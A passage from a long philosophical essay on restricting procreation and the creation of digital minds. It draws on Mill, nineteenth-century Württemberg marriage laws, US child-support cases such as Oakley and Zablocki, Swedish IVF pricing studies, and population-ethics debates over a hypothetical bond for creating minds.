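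Mill's argument is strongest for a life so bad that it is worse than not existing, and he may partly have had this in mind when he wrote that a life can be "a curse or a blessing". But he requires ordinary chances of a desirable existence, which is a much higher standard. Many day labourers' children lacked such chances and presumably still had lives worth living. To show that their parents wronged them, Mill would need something like Hurley and Weinberg's view that people can have claims against being created on certain terms, even if they end up no worse off. He asserts such a claim without explaining its basis.

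If he is right that the child has this claim, the law might still be justified, because preventing a wrong can be worthwhile even when nobody benefits. But the council could not honestly tell a refused couple that it was acting for their child's sake, only that it was making sure no child with a grievance would exist.

Mill's own proposal for schooling suggests a less drastic answer. He thought the state should require parents to educate their children and help poor parents with the fees. If a child's prospects are poor because the parents lack money, a subsidy can improve them, but a marriage ban cannot help that child. Someone would have to pay for the subsidy, though, and the communities of Württemberg were trying to avoid that expense.

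The case of the wage-earners is much simpler. In the *Principles*, Mill holds that wages depend on the number of labourers relative to the capital available to hire them, so more labourers means lower pay. A thirty-year-old weaver already exists when his neighbours marry. If their children later compete with him for work, he is worse off than he would have been without them, and nobody has to compare his life with never existing. Hanson's contract lawyer, who loses work to copies of an upload, would be in the same position.

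That means the weaver was harmed, but showing that his neighbours wronged him takes a further argument. Mill suggests one when he imagines each labourer regarding anyone with too many children "as doing him a wrong", because those children take up a place he was entitled to share. He also considers the objection that one man's children make no noticeable difference to wages. He answers that one soldier who runs away doesn't lose the battle either, but still disgraces himself.

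This argument supports a different law. Mill describes the wrong as having more children than "the circumstances of society allowed to each", which sounds like an equal limit for every family, but the marriage laws set no limit on family size. A master weaver with eight children could add as many competitors to the labour market as a day labourer with eight, yet only the labourer had trouble getting permission to marry.

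In the *Principles*, Mill thinks the duty not to have too many children could justifiably become a legal one only after most labourers accepted it and were following it voluntarily, a condition he does not repeat in *On Liberty*. He adds that even then a law would be unnecessary if women had the same rights of citizenship as men, since women bore most of the burden of large families and would choose to have fewer children.

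### The petition of 1865

In January 1865 Württemberg's workers' associations petitioned the king to abolish the restrictions on marriage. According to Lipp, they complained that the restrictions curtailed their "natural right" to marry and prevented the "civil equality" of the working class.

These complaints are separate. If the king had banned everyone from marrying, he would have removed the inequality but violated the natural right more widely. If he had chosen half of all couples by lottery and let only them marry, he would have treated rich and poor the same, but a labourer who lost could still have said that he had a right to marry. Marta could likewise complain of unequal treatment or of being denied a right.

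The equality complaint is easier to establish because it needs no theory of natural rights. The exemption from the age limit, for example, was unequal because if 24 was too young to marry, it was too young for a rich farmer's son as well. The property test is harder to dismiss, since money helps to feed children, but the law gave a worker with a steady wage no way to prove that he could feed them too.

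The natural right to marry is a weaker basis for a complaint about creating minds, so Marta can use only part of the petitioners' argument. Marriage gave a couple the right to live together and a recognised place in the community, as well as the right to have children. Someone could think that all adults are entitled to marry without thinking they are entitled to create as many people as they like, or any at all.

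The petitioners had some middle-class allies. In the late 1860s the economist Karl Braun called the "compulsory celibacy" uneconomic, unjust and immoral, and mocked the communities for their "overpopulation-anxiety fever". In 1853 Moritz Mohl, a democratic member of the Württemberg parliament, had argued that freer trade and freedom to marry would reduce births outside marriage more than restrictions would. There is now fairly good evidence on that question.

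### What the laws prevented

Some historians have doubted that the laws did much. Guinnane and Ogilvie (2013) review the dispute in *A Two-Tiered Demographic System*. The historian Klaus-Jürgen Matz found that officials rejected only about 6 percent of the marriage applications he studied. Prevented marriages ranged from 0.35 percent of the number allowed in Stuttgart to more than 9 percent in some rural districts. These figures could overstate the laws' effect, because a couple refused once might succeed later. They could also greatly understate it, because they leave out people who expected a refusal and never applied. A Württemberg official suspected as early as 1861 that there were many such people.

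A better test is to see what happened when the laws ended. Knodel (1967), in *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany*, compared marriage and illegitimacy before and after repeal, and compared the restrictive states with states where people could already marry freely. The second comparison matters because Württemberg repealed its restrictions at the end of a war and the start of a new empire, either of which might have changed how many people married. Events that affected all of Germany should show up in both groups of states.

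Knodel concluded that the laws prevented marriages but were far less effective at limiting births. Lipp's figures fit this. In 1850, 6 percent of babies in West Prussia, where couples could marry freely, had unmarried parents, compared with 12.9 percent in Württemberg. Württemberg's share fell from 18 to 8 percent within four years of repeal and later settled at about 4 percent. Lipp also reports steep falls in Bavaria and Hesse, though Bavaria is a less clear example because it had not fully repealed its controls.

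Statewide figures average cities that rarely refused permission to marry with villages that often did. Guinnane and Ogilvie therefore studied the small Württemberg communities of Wildberg, Ebhausen and Auingen. They reconstructed individual families by linking baptisms, marriages and burials in parish registers from 1558 to 1914, and compared each community before and after the repeal.

All three had a marriage boom after the repeal, followed by a brief baby boom. Marriages then fell back to their earlier level, which suggests that a backlog of couples had been waiting to marry. The share of babies born to unmarried parents immediately dropped by about half and stayed lower for the rest of the century. A postwar rush to marry might explain some of the boom, but not why illegitimacy stayed low for decades. Better wages and freer movement may have helped too, as Mohl had predicted.

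Guinnane and Ogilvie describe a population split into "insiders", who could marry, and "outsiders", who could not. Outsider men often left, while more of the women stayed and remained single. In Wildberg, 30 percent of the women who died aged 50 or over between 1875 and 1899 had never married. Insiders tended to marry late but had very large families. Married women in their twenties had a child about every other year.

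In the three communities, between 22 and 41 percent of babies died before their first birthday in the quarter-centuries from 1800 to 1874, depending on the place, the period and the baby's sex. These figures seem to cover mainly the children of married couples, who had passed the means test. Guinnane and Ogilvie suspect the main cause was that mothers breastfed very little, perhaps because they had too much work. If so, the councils' property checks did not address the main cause of infant death. The high death rate also makes Mill's standard awkward to apply, because the "ordinary chances" of a child in these villages were terrible.

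The outsiders' children had even higher mortality and were about twice as likely to be stillborn, although Guinnane and Ogilvie give no separate death rate for them. Their mothers were more likely to be poor and to have to keep working late in pregnancy. Marriage would not have ended their poverty, so the law probably explains only part of this difference.

The laws prevented some births, since outsiders who stayed had fewer children than they would have had in marriage. In other cases they only moved the births elsewhere. Antonia Wittel, a tailor's daughter, left for America with her fiancé and the youngest of her three children because her village would not let her marry, and the village paid for the voyage. Overall, the laws reduced births much less than lawmakers had hoped. Müller's *Heiratsalter und Ehehindernisse in Stuttgart-Feuerbach im 19. und frühen 20. Jahrhundert* reports that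 the restrictions did not lower the birth rate in Feuerbach, a village near Stuttgart that later became an industrial town, and that births outside marriage rose dramatically.

The diplomat in Munich whom Mill quotes overlooked births outside marriage when he praised Bavaria for strictly enforcing its marriage rule, which he thought had averted extreme poverty. By the middle of the century, 20 to 25 percent of Bavarian babies had unmarried parents.

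### Children born without permission

Neither Mill nor, in Lipp's account, the petitioners discussed whether these children had a complaint against the law itself. Mill thought poor parents might wrong a child by having it. But if they have the child anyway, the state may also wrong it by denying it a place in a recognised family. Whether the child can say the law made it worse off depends on whether it would have existed without the law.

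Lipp reports that in December 1858 Magdalene Schneider, a pregnant maid from Kiebingen, asked her village council for permission to marry her longtime fiancé, a mason named Wendelin Raidt. She had no property, and he had 100 gulden in land and 95 in cash. That was five short of the 200 florins Mill reports as the threshold for villages, though it may have changed by then. The council refused. Six months later she gave birth to a daughter, and the authorities locked her up for two days. Raidt's village also refused the couple. They appealed to a higher authority and got permission after two years, by which time they had a second child.

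Schneider was already carrying her first daughter when the council refused. If it had agreed, the same girl would have been born to married parents, so she can complain that the refusal made her worse off. She is like the children in Parfit's example whom doctors could have treated during pregnancy. The second child is more like those in his other programme, where the women would have waited before conceiving. If the couple had married in December 1858, they would almost certainly have conceived their next child at a different moment and so had a different child. The refusal therefore did not make the second child worse off, provided its life was worth living.

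Even the first daughter has a weaker case against the law than against the council. Without the law, her parents might have married years earlier and had other children instead. So she can say that the council's decision made her worse off, but she can be much less sure that parliament's decision in 1833 did.

The children have a stronger complaint about what officials did after they were born. Jacob Gerber, a stonemason, lived with Pauline Maier in Esslingen, where the council would not let them marry because he came from elsewhere and had no property. The police pursued him for eighteen years. In 1846 he begged the council to let him marry and not to separate him from his three "abandoned orphans". He wrote that the police had repeatedly fetched him merely for sleeping in a separate room of the house where Maier lived. Each new refusal kept him away from three children who already existed,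 and who would have been the same children if the council had said yes.

The council could have replied that if it let couples marry once they had children, everyone would have children first and apply afterwards. This is a serious point about deterrence and might justify fining Gerber. But the argument is much harder to justify to his children, who were in no position to obey or break the rule.

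The same could happen under the bond, and Marta has a better chance of hiding a computer than Schneider had of hiding a pregnancy. Suppose she secretly runs her design at home without paying the $200,000, and the law gives votes and legal protection only to bonded minds. The mind she creates can't report mistreatment without revealing that it exists illegally. Without the bond requirement, she would have run the same file openly, and arguably the same mind would have existed with full legal standing. It can therefore claim that the law made it worse off, which Schneider's second child could not.

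Lawmakers could avoid wronging the mind by punishing only Marta and giving it the same standing and support as Joel's. But Marta has only $30,000, so a fine could not cover what the mind needs, and the public would have to pay the rest. If enough people did the same, the bond would no longer protect the common fund. The communities of Württemberg faced a similar choice between paying for children they had tried to prevent and making those children bear part of the rule's burden. Larger towns often expelled poor, unmarried women from elsewhere as soon as they became pregnant, so that their home communities would have to support them and their babies.

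## A court order and a clinic's price: forbidden to have children, or unable to afford them

In 1999, more than a century after Württemberg ended its marriage controls, a Wisconsin judge made a man's freedom to have children depend on whether he could support them. David Oakley had nine children by four women and owed more than $25,000 in child support. Judge Fred Hazlewood ordered him not to have another child while on probation unless he could show that he was supporting the nine and could support one more.

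Oakley had pleaded no contest to three counts of intentionally refusing to pay. The prosecutors wanted six years in prison, on top of three he already faced in another county. Hazlewood called Oakley's defaults inexcusable but recognized that he could pay little from prison. He sentenced Oakley to three years in prison on one count. On the other two he imposed an eight-year term, which Oakley would serve only if he violated his five-year probation. The order about children was a condition of that probation.

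### The majority's reasons

In *State of Wisconsin v. David W. Oakley* (2001), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the order by four votes to three. Both sides agreed that the right to have children is fundamental. The US Supreme Court had called it "one of the basic civil rights of man" in *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a 1942 case about sterilising repeat offenders. A state that restricts such a right must normally show that it has a compelling reason and restricts the right no more than that reason requires.

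Justice Jon Wilcox wrote for the majority that convicted people have less liberty than others, so a condition of probation only has to be reasonably related to rehabilitation and not overly broad. He thought the order helped to rehabilitate Oakley by keeping him from adding victims if he went on refusing to pay. He did not think it was too broad, because it set no limit on the number of his children, would expire with his probation, and let him have another child if he made efforts to support the ones he had. Wilcox added that the state could have sent Oakley to prison for years, where he also could not have fathered a child.

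The comparison with prison is weaker than it looks. The Supreme Court of Ohio rejected the same argument three years later in *The State of Ohio v. Talty*. A prison may deny a burglar conjugal visits to keep the prison secure, but that reason no longer applies once he is living at home. The state needs a separate reason for each freedom it takes from him, and it can't justify a restriction by pointing out that it could have taken more.

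### Refusing to pay and being unable to pay

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley objected in her dissent that the majority had put a fundamental liberty on "a sliding scale of wealth", and she called the order a "credit check" on the right to have children. Justice William Bablitch, who voted with the majority, replied that he would probably have joined her if the case had been about ability to pay, but he thought it was about a man who refused to pay. The two justices therefore disagreed mainly about whether this order made the right to have children depend on wealth.

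The wording of the order favours Bradley, because it required Oakley to meet his children's needs, not just to pay what he could. The majority pointed out that Wisconsin courts usually set child support as a percentage of income, so any parent can afford it. But if Oakley earned $25,000 a year, about what Hazlewood expected, and had to pay 30 percent of it, he would owe $7,500, or about $833 per child. Paying all of it would satisfy the support order but would not meet the needs of nine children. Hazlewood himself had said that Oakley "could not reasonably be expected to fully support them".

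The majority dealt with this by reading the order as if it required only honest effort, and Bablitch expected that a judge would amend it if Oakley showed good faith. On that reading, the order does not discriminate by wealth, because it would restrict a rich man who pays nothing but not a poor man who pays his share. As the order is actually worded, though, a poor man can do everything the law requires and still fail to meet its condition.

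The evidence that Oakley had refused to pay was also weaker than the majority had suggested. The court denied his request for reconsideration later that year, in *State v. David W. Oakley* (2001), but withdrew some of its statements about his past. Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that the record supported his claim that he had paid more than 70 percent of the support he owed before the order. She found persistent refusal only in the first four months of 1998, the period covered by the charges.

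### Redhail's marriage licence

In *Zablocki v. Redhail* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court had already struck down a similar test in Wisconsin. Anyone under a court order to support a child who lived elsewhere needed a judge's permission to marry. To get it, they had to show that their payments were up to date and that the child was neither receiving public assistance nor likely to receive it.

Redhail had become a father while still at school. A court ordered him to pay $109 a month, but he was unemployed and destitute for more than two years and paid nothing. In 1974 he wanted to marry a woman who was expecting his child, and the county clerk refused him a licence. By then he owed more than $3,700. Even if he had paid in full, he would have failed the test, because his daughter would still have needed public assistance.

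The majority found that the law did little for children like her. Stopping a man without money from marrying does not support his children, and if he has money, the state can take it from his wages. The law could even hurt the children by preventing him from marrying someone whose income would help support them. It also did not stop couples from having more children, since they could have them outside marriage, as in Württemberg.

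Several justices who agreed with the result disagreed about what was wrong with the law. Potter Stewart thought that it took away a liberty and that unequal treatment was irrelevant. John Paul Stevens objected to the inequality. Among parents who had paid everything they owed, he wrote, "the rich may marry and the poor may not", because only the poor had children on public assistance. Württemberg's workers had made both complaints in their 1865 petition, in which they appealed to a natural right and to civil equality.

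Lewis Powell thought a state could refuse permission to parents who were able to pay and chose not to, but had to make an exception for those who could not pay. By that standard, the order against Oakley is acceptable if it required him to try to pay, but not if it required him to have enough money for ten children.

### Ohio and "7 children or 77"

In Ohio, Sean Talty had six or seven children and owed about $38,700 in child support for three of them. A judge ordered him to make "all reasonable efforts to avoid conceiving another child" for five years. The state's supreme court cancelled the order because it gave Talty no way to get the ban lifted, even if he paid everything. Oakley's order did give him a way to get the ban lifted, so the ruling left open whether an order like his would be valid in Ohio.

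In *State v. Chapman* (2020), the Supreme Court of Ohio struck down a ban on London Chapman, a father of eleven, having more children, even though he could have ended it by proving that he was supporting the children he had. The court reasoned that his crime was failing to pay what he could afford, regardless of how many children he had. If he could afford $1,000 a month and paid it, he would be obeying the law whether he had "7 children or 77". A judge could instead order him to work, send him to job training or restrict his spending. The court narrowed the test it had used in *Chapman* in 2026, but according to Court News Ohio's *Court Upholds Drug and Alcohol Restrictions for Theft Offender*, the test still applies to conditions that no statute lists, such as a ban on having children.

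The Ohio court was right that fathering more children is not Chapman's offence, but its example leaves out the effect on the children he already has. If he pays $1,000 a month for 7 children, each gets about $143, but if he pays the same amount for 77, each gets about $13.

### Oakley and his future partners

Oakley is the most obvious person to complain about his order. If he could pay and refused, his complaint is weak, because he could have lifted the ban by paying the support he already owed his children. If he could not pay, he could have been sent to prison for eight years for having another child while poor.

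His conviction does not fully answer this. Suppose a second man refused to pay for the same four months, got the same order, and then inherited $500,000. Once he proved that he could support all his children, he would be free to have another, while Oakley, who inherited nothing, would still be forbidden to. The state may punish both men for refusing, but they did the same thing, and only one of them can get out of this part of the punishment.

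A woman who wanted to have a child with Oakley would have her own complaint, since no court had convicted her of anything. She might earn enough to raise the child alone, but the order depended only on whether Oakley could meet the child's needs. Stevens had criticised the law in Redhail's case for similarly assuming that a father would never marry a woman with a job.

Her position would be worse if she were already pregnant. Oakley would break the order only when the child was born, so Bradley warned that the woman would have to choose between having an abortion and being responsible for his imprisonment. Justice Patrick Crooks replied that this distracted from Oakley's refusal to support his nine children. That may be a fair reply to Oakley, but it does not address the burden on the woman. A prisoner's wife also loses the chance to conceive with him, so a burden on a partner is not necessarily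 a wrong, but an ordinary prison sentence does not give anyone a reason to press her to end a pregnancy.

### The nine children and the tenth

The nine children exist whatever Oakley does next, so the order can protect them in the ordinary sense. If he pays $7,500 a year and a tenth child gets an equal share, each of the nine gets $750 instead of about $833. Preventing a tenth birth would prevent that loss. The order might also give Oakley a reason to pay, if he wanted another child badly enough.

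This protection lasts only as long as the threat of prison deters Oakley. If he has a tenth child anyway and the judge sends him to prison, he stops earning and all ten children lose his support. Bradley quoted a federal appeals court that had seen the same problem with a similar order. Deducting money from his wages would help the nine children more directly, without putting their support at risk if he disobeyed.

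The majority also wanted to protect future children. Bablitch wrote that the next child would be "a victim from the day it is born". But the order cannot benefit that child by preventing its birth. If Oakley obeys and never has another child, there is no tenth child to be better off. If he spends three years paying his debts and then has a child, it will almost certainly be a different child from the one he would have had at the start. If he disobeys, the tenth child will have a father in prison, which is probably worse for the child than being born with no order in force.

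There could be an exception if Oakley was already going to conceive a particular child at a particular moment, and the order led him to start paying before then without changing that moment. This child would gain, but from the payments, and a judge could get the same result by ordering Oakley to work.

Prevention could still spare a child a life not worth living, and Bablitch did predict neglect or worse. But having a father who pays too little is far less bad than that. Like the German marriage laws, the order may prevent the existence of a child who would have a grievance, without benefiting that child. Whether a child who is never conceived could have a complaint is a separate question.

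### Couples whom nobody forbids

These courts discussed a right to be free from government interference. A couple can have this right in full and still have no child because they cannot afford in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb.

Sweden has unusually good evidence on what such couples lose. Bögl, Moshfegh and colleagues (*The Economics of Infertility*, 2024) linked the country's population register to records of prescriptions, hospital visits, births, incomes and marriages. They counted a childless woman as infertile if she started fertility treatment, which also showed that she wanted a child. By this measure, about one woman in eight experiences infertility before having a child. Roughly three-quarters of those who start treatment give birth within eight years.

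The researchers studied women who conceived within three years of starting treatment. That first pregnancy ended in a live birth for 80 percent of them and in a miscarriage or stillbirth, which is largely a matter of chance, for the other 20 percent. Comparing all women who end up with children to those who do not would be misleading, because they may also differ in health, age or how long they kept trying. The two groups in the study had similar trends in medication and work income beforehand, and the researchers followed them for up to ten years afterwards.

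A failed first pregnancy lowered a woman's long-run chance of having a child by 33 percentage points. It also raised the share of women who had ever taken medication for depression or anxiety by about 4 percentage points, from about 25 percent. Most of these women later had a child. Among those still childless after five years, the increase in medication was 48 percent. Their partners also took more medication. Couples who remained childless were 6 percentage points more likely to divorce.

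Remaining childless did not make the women richer in the long run. Mothers' work income fell by 56 percent around the birth, but after about seven years they earned as much as the women who had no child. Partners in childless couples eventually earned slightly less than fathers.

Some of the women who stayed childless may have stopped trying after they became depressed or their marriages failed, which could distort the comparison with them. The wider comparison avoids this problem and gives a similar answer. If the whole 4-point rise came from the 33-point fall in the chance of a child, remaining childless would raise medication by about 12 points, which is 48 percent of 25. Some of that increase could still come from the grief of losing a pregnancy rather than from childlessness. But Bögl and colleagues got broadly similar results when they compared women who conceived soon after starting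 treatment with women who did not.

### What happens when the price goes up

Swedish public insurance pays for up to three cycles of IVF for childless women, but only below an age limit that has varied between regions and over time. A typical course of 2.7 cycles costs a woman about $327 with coverage and about $8,775 without it, which is roughly two months of an average couple's disposable income. Waiting lists make it hard to time treatment exactly, so women just below and just above the limit should be alike in most ways except the price they pay.

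Each month, about 24 in every 10,000 childless women just below the limit started IVF. Just above it, about 12 fewer did, a drop of 51 percent. Births fell in proportion, and the success rate of treatment did not change.

The effect was much larger for poorer women. Bögl and colleagues estimate that the lack of coverage above the age limit prevented 70 percent of the IVF births expected with coverage among women with below-median incomes, and 21 percent among women with above-median incomes. These figures are less certain than the drop at the limit, because they assume that the trend among younger women would have continued in a straight line for years.

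Poorer couples did not seem to want children less. Across Sweden, women in the top tenth of incomes are only about 2 percentage points more likely to have a child without fertility treatment than women in the bottom tenth. IVF adds only about 6 percent to the cost of raising a child, which a Swedish bank puts at about $135,000 over 18 years, after government support. But couples have to pay the clinic upfront, which the researchers suggest could explain about a third of the drop among the poorest tenth, if couples at all incomes are otherwise equally sensitive to price.

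However, insurance does not necessarily help the poor most. If Sweden covered every infertile woman, about 64 percent of the money would go to households with above-median incomes, because they use IVF more. In the United States, some states require private insurers to cover treatment. *Utilization of Infertility Treatments* (Bitler and Schmidt, 2011) found that the clearest increase in treatment under these mandates was among older, more educated women, mainly in fertility drugs and artificial insemination. These women have more fertility problems and are more likely to have the private insurance that the mandates cover. A poor woman without such insurance can still be priced out of treatment after a mandate takes effect.

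### Does being priced out wrong anyone?

The Swedish couples who never have a child seem to lose about as much as they would if a court had forbidden them to have one. In Redhail's case, Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, made a similar point about marriage. The Court had just upheld a rule that ended a disabled man's social security benefits when he married. Rehnquist argued that such a rule could make marriage impossible in practice for some people, much as Wisconsin's law made it legally impossible for others, and that this distinction did not justify treating the two laws differently. The majority replied that the benefits rule created no direct legal obstacle to marriage and had cost the couple only about $20 a month.

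Rehnquist was right that the loss can be the same, but people can suffer equal losses without being equally wronged. Conceiving a child costs Oakley almost nothing and takes nobody else's work, so the state has to threaten him to stop him. IVF requires doctors, nurses, drugs and a laboratory, and a couple who claim a right to free IVF are claiming that other people must provide all this or pay for it. A claim to be left alone is much easier to establish than a claim to other people's work.

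The state also enforces the clinic's price. The police would remove a couple who used the laboratory without paying, so a lack of money also comes down to someone stopping them. But the police would also remove a rich couple who refused to pay. And unlike the ban on Redhail's marriage, which paid no one, the fee pays for labour and materials that the couple use up.

So a clinic that charges what treatment costs does not wrong the people who cannot afford it. These couples may suffer more than disappointment, needing medication and losing their marriages, but a serious harm is not always a wrong. They sometimes have a claim against someone else.

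If a country promises to treat diseases according to need, infertile couples have some claim on its health service, because the World Health Organization has classified infertility as a disease since 2009. But they can claim only fair consideration, since the same budget has to pay for cancer treatment and hip replacements. A Swedish woman could more easily object that her region ended coverage at a younger age than the region next door. Her complaint would be that a public fund treats similar people differently, and she could make it even if IVF were cheap.

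A price can also wrong people when the state controls the only way to get something. *Boddie v. Connecticut*, a 1971 case that several justices cited in *Zablocki*, concerned a fee for filing for divorce. Only a court could end a marriage, so people who couldn't pay the fee had to stay married. The US Supreme Court held that Connecticut could not keep them out of court because they couldn't pay. A private clinic is different because it did not cause the couple's infertility and does not stop anyone else from treating them.

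If a couple are poor because their society has treated them unjustly, that injustice wrongs them too. But it would wrong them even if they wanted a car instead of a child, and the clinic is usually not responsible for it.

The points above concern the fairness objection. The make-up objection applies equally whether a price or a ban kept people from having children. If 70 percent of potential IVF births in poorer households don't happen, but only 21 percent of those in richer households, the next generation has the same composition whether a clinic's price or a law prevented them. Someone who thinks this composition is bad has as much reason to worry about the price as about a court order, even if the clinic has wronged nobody.

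### The cost of computing and the cost of permission

Marta could face either kind of obstacle. Suppose the hardware to run her design costs $40,000 and she has $30,000. Then she is priced out, much like a couple who cannot afford IVF, and chipmakers do not wrong her by charging what the chips cost. Now suppose the hardware costs $10,000, so only the $200,000 bond stops her from running her design. Her position is then similar to Oakley's, except that she has never refused to support anyone.

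Wilcox conceded that Oakley might well have won if his failure to pay had not been deliberate, and Bablitch said much the same. So even the justices who upheld the order give little support to a bond that everyone must post. Their reasoning would support a narrower rule. If Joel could pay for the mind he has already created but stopped doing so, the law might bar him from running another until he paid what he could. That rule would depend on what Joel had done, so a poor creator who paid her share would not be barred.

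Marta cannot assume that she has Oakley's rights, though. American courts developed the right to have children in cases about marriage, contraception and sterilisation, and it does not obviously cover running a file on a computer. If it does not, she may not be able to use Stewart's argument that the state has invaded a protected liberty. Stevens's point about rich and poor is easier to adapt, although he also relied on the special importance of marriage. Marta can ask why Joel may do something that she may not, when she too could pay a mind's bills as they came due.

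The bond pays for the new mind's own electricity and hardware, which are real costs that someone has to meet, so a defender could say it is more like the clinic's fee than the court's order. But suppose Sweden required infertile couples to deposit the whole $135,000 cost of raising a child before a clinic could treat them. For an average couple, that is nearly three years of disposable income. Most couples who could afford to raise a child could not pay the deposit, and the law would be shutting them out, not the cost of children. The law shuts Marta out in the same way when it demands money now for electricity the mind will not use for decades.

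The case for asking in advance gets stronger as the number of minds grows. The judges who rejected these orders relied on other ways of making parents pay, such as deductions from wages. These would work for Marta if she created one mind, but not for someone who created 10,000 in an afternoon, because no ordinary wage could support them all. A state could accept proof of a steady income for a first mind and require a deposit for every mind after that. This would deal with the creators who most endanger the common fund without shutting out people who want only one mind.

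Lawmakers could also restrict creation without an obvious ban. Suppose they replaced the bond with a $150,000 tax on the computing each new mind needs. If the tax covered the actual costs a new mind imposes on the neighbours, it would resemble the clinic's fee, and Marta would have little to complain about unless her poverty were itself unjust. If lawmakers chose the figure because few people could pay it, she would have the same complaint as before. If the state owned all the hardware that can run a mind and charged more than she could pay, she would also have a complaint like the one in *Boddie*, since she would have nowhere else to go.

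## Two applicants and one place: the mind never created and the mind created instead

When computing capacity is scarce, a bond can determine which mind exists rather than how many. Suppose the country has room for one more mind. Ada applies first and would get the place if there were no bond, but she cannot post the $200,000. Ben is next in line and can post it, so the mind he wants to create runs instead of hers.

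Suppose also that we could measure how well a whole life goes for the mind that lives it, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Ada's mind would have had a life worth 80. Ben's mind has a life worth 50, because its design gives it bouts of panic that nobody could remove without turning it into a different mind. The choice affects no one else, except that Ada is disappointed.

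Ada can complain about being shut out whatever the figures are. The question here is whether either of the minds can complain too.

### Why Ada's mind seems to have no complaint

Jan Narveson gave the classic argument in 1967. He thought we should judge an act by asking whose happiness it affects. Suppose we listed everyone who ever lives and how the bond affected each of them. Ada, Ben and Ben's mind would be on the list. So would a child who dies at five, and her death is a loss to her because her life was much shorter than it might have been. Ada's mind never existed, so it would not be on the list, and no one could hold a complaint about the missing 80 units of well-being.

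Roberts and Wasserman (2009) observe in *Harming Future Persons* that few of us believe we can wrong people by not bringing them into existence.

The lawmakers still need to consider how the life of Ada's mind would go when they decide whether to keep the bond. *Mistakes with nonexistent people* separates those who will not exist whatever we choose from those who would exist if we chose one of the options. The lawmakers can ignore the minds that nobody will ever design, but if they drop the bond, Ada's mind will be a real mind with real claims. Narveson's argument shows only that they do not wrong it if they keep the bond.

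### A benefit with no matching loss

Ben's mind has a life worth living, so it seems natural to say that Ben benefited it by creating it. Parfit defended this kind of claim in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. The usual objection is that a benefit has to leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and Ben's mind would not have been worse off without its life, because it would not have existed. Parfit accepted that never existing would not have been worse for someone, but replied that coming into existence can still be good for them. If saving a newborn's life is good for the child, he saw no need to deny that starting its life was also good for it.

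Ada's mind does not lose 80 by never being created, because there is nobody for that loss to be bad for. This holds even if existing gives Ben's mind 50, since Ben's mind exists and can benefit.

In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer goes further than Parfit and holds that a happy life is better for the person who has it than never existing. This seems to imply that never existing would have been worse for that person, which Parfit wanted to avoid. Spencer rejects the implication by analogy with preferences. A miserable man can wish he had never been born, and a world without him fits his preferences better than the actual one, although he would have no preferences in that world. Similarly, Ben's mind can truthfully say that existing is better for it, even though nothing would have been worse for it if Ada had got the place. By the same reasoning,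 Ada's mind has lost nothing.

Ingmar Persson disagrees, arguing in *Inclusive Ethics* that people who never exist are merely possible beings for whom not existing is worse than a good life. *Persson's merely possible persons* replies that his argument is invalid and has false premises, and that a repaired version still depends on very doubtful premises. Even if Persson is right and Ada's mind did lose out, Ben's mind would have lost out if the lawmakers had given Ada the place, and so would every other mind that anyone could have run there. Whoever gives out the last place has to leave out all but one of these minds, so being left out could hardly be enough to show that someone was wronged.

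### Roberts on which losses count

Melinda Roberts allows that someone who never exists can incur a loss, in the sense that others could have given them more well-being and gave them less. On her view, which she calls Variabilism, the moral significance of a loss depends on whether the person exists in the outcome where they incur it. Roberts applies this to abortion in *Scholarship*, a summary of her work. She argues that after an early abortion a person never comes into existence, and that this loss "has no moral significance at all". A late abortion is ordinarily different, because the person who incurs the loss already exists.

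On this view, the 80 units that Ada's mind goes without do not count, because that mind does not exist in the outcome where it goes without them. If Ben could have given his mind a life worth 65 by running it on better hardware, but did not, its loss of 15 would count in full. If its life were worth minus 30, creating it would impose a loss of 30 on a mind that exists, and that loss would count too.

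This view fits what most people think about such cases, and it doesn't divide minds into those that matter and those that don't, since Ada's mind would matter as much as Ben's if it ran. But by itself the view gives the lawmakers no reason to prefer a life worth 80 to a life worth 50. Whichever mind gets the place, only the other mind loses anything, and its loss doesn't count. This would be true even if the life of Ben's mind were worth only 1. Anyone who thinks the lawmakers should care about the difference needs a reason other than what either mind loses.

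### Miserable minds and happy minds

Roberts's view is partly meant to explain the procreation asymmetry, which Jeff McMahan named in 1981. A mind's future misery is a strong reason not to create it, but most people don't think anyone is obliged to create a mind because it would be happy. Suppose Ben withdraws and the last place stays empty, so that only the bond stops Ada from running her file on an idle machine. Most people would still say that nobody has failed in a duty to the mind she would have created. They would also say that running the file would be wrong if that mind's life would be worth minus 80. It is puzzling that 80 units of suffering should matter so much more than 80 units of happiness.

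Chappell, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that the asymmetry comes from how demanding the two duties would be, not from any deep principle. It is usually easy to avoid creating a miserable child, while bringing up a happy one takes decades of work. If that is right, the asymmetry should shrink when creating someone is easy, as it may be for digital minds. Spencer describes a case that tests this, in which we can create a happy person, Joy, by pressing a button, and she will never interact with any of us. Spencer thinks it is still permissible not to press it. Someone who disagrees should probably accept that we would have many new reasons to create digital minds if doing so were easy.

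Any other explanation has to count the good things in a possible life in some way. Suppose Ada's mind would have 100 units of good in its life and 20 of bad. If the 100 did not count at all, the 20 would be a reason against creating it, and it would be wrong to create almost anyone. McMahan therefore considers whether the good in a possible life can cancel out the bad without giving anyone a reason to create that life.

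In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020), Johann Frick explains how this could work by comparing creation to promising. If I know that I couldn't keep a promise, I have a reason not to make it, but being able to keep a promise gives me no reason to make one. Frick thinks that our reasons to make people happy are also conditional, because they apply only if those people exist. If Ada runs her mind, she owes it a good life. She can meet that standard by running it and treating it well, or by never running it. If it were bound to be miserable, she could meet the standard only by not running it.

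A simpler idea is to judge each option by whether it is better or worse for those who actually exist. Spencer, following the philosopher Caspar Hare, calls this strong actualism. It explains why nobody does wrong by not creating Joy, since there is no Joy for it to be worse for. But it gives the lawmakers no guidance about Ada and Ben. If Ben's mind runs, running it was better for that mind and worse for nobody who exists, so it was the right choice. If Ada's mind had run instead, that would have been the right choice for the same reason.

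Spencer points out that the results are even stranger when both lives are bad. Suppose we must create either a mind whose life is worth minus 30 or one whose life is worth minus 60, and we create the less miserable one. The other does not exist, so its suffering does not count, and it follows that we should have created it instead. Spencer thinks this is clearly false. He amends the view so that an act that would be wrong if we did it cannot become permissible just because we don't do it.

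### What the total view counts

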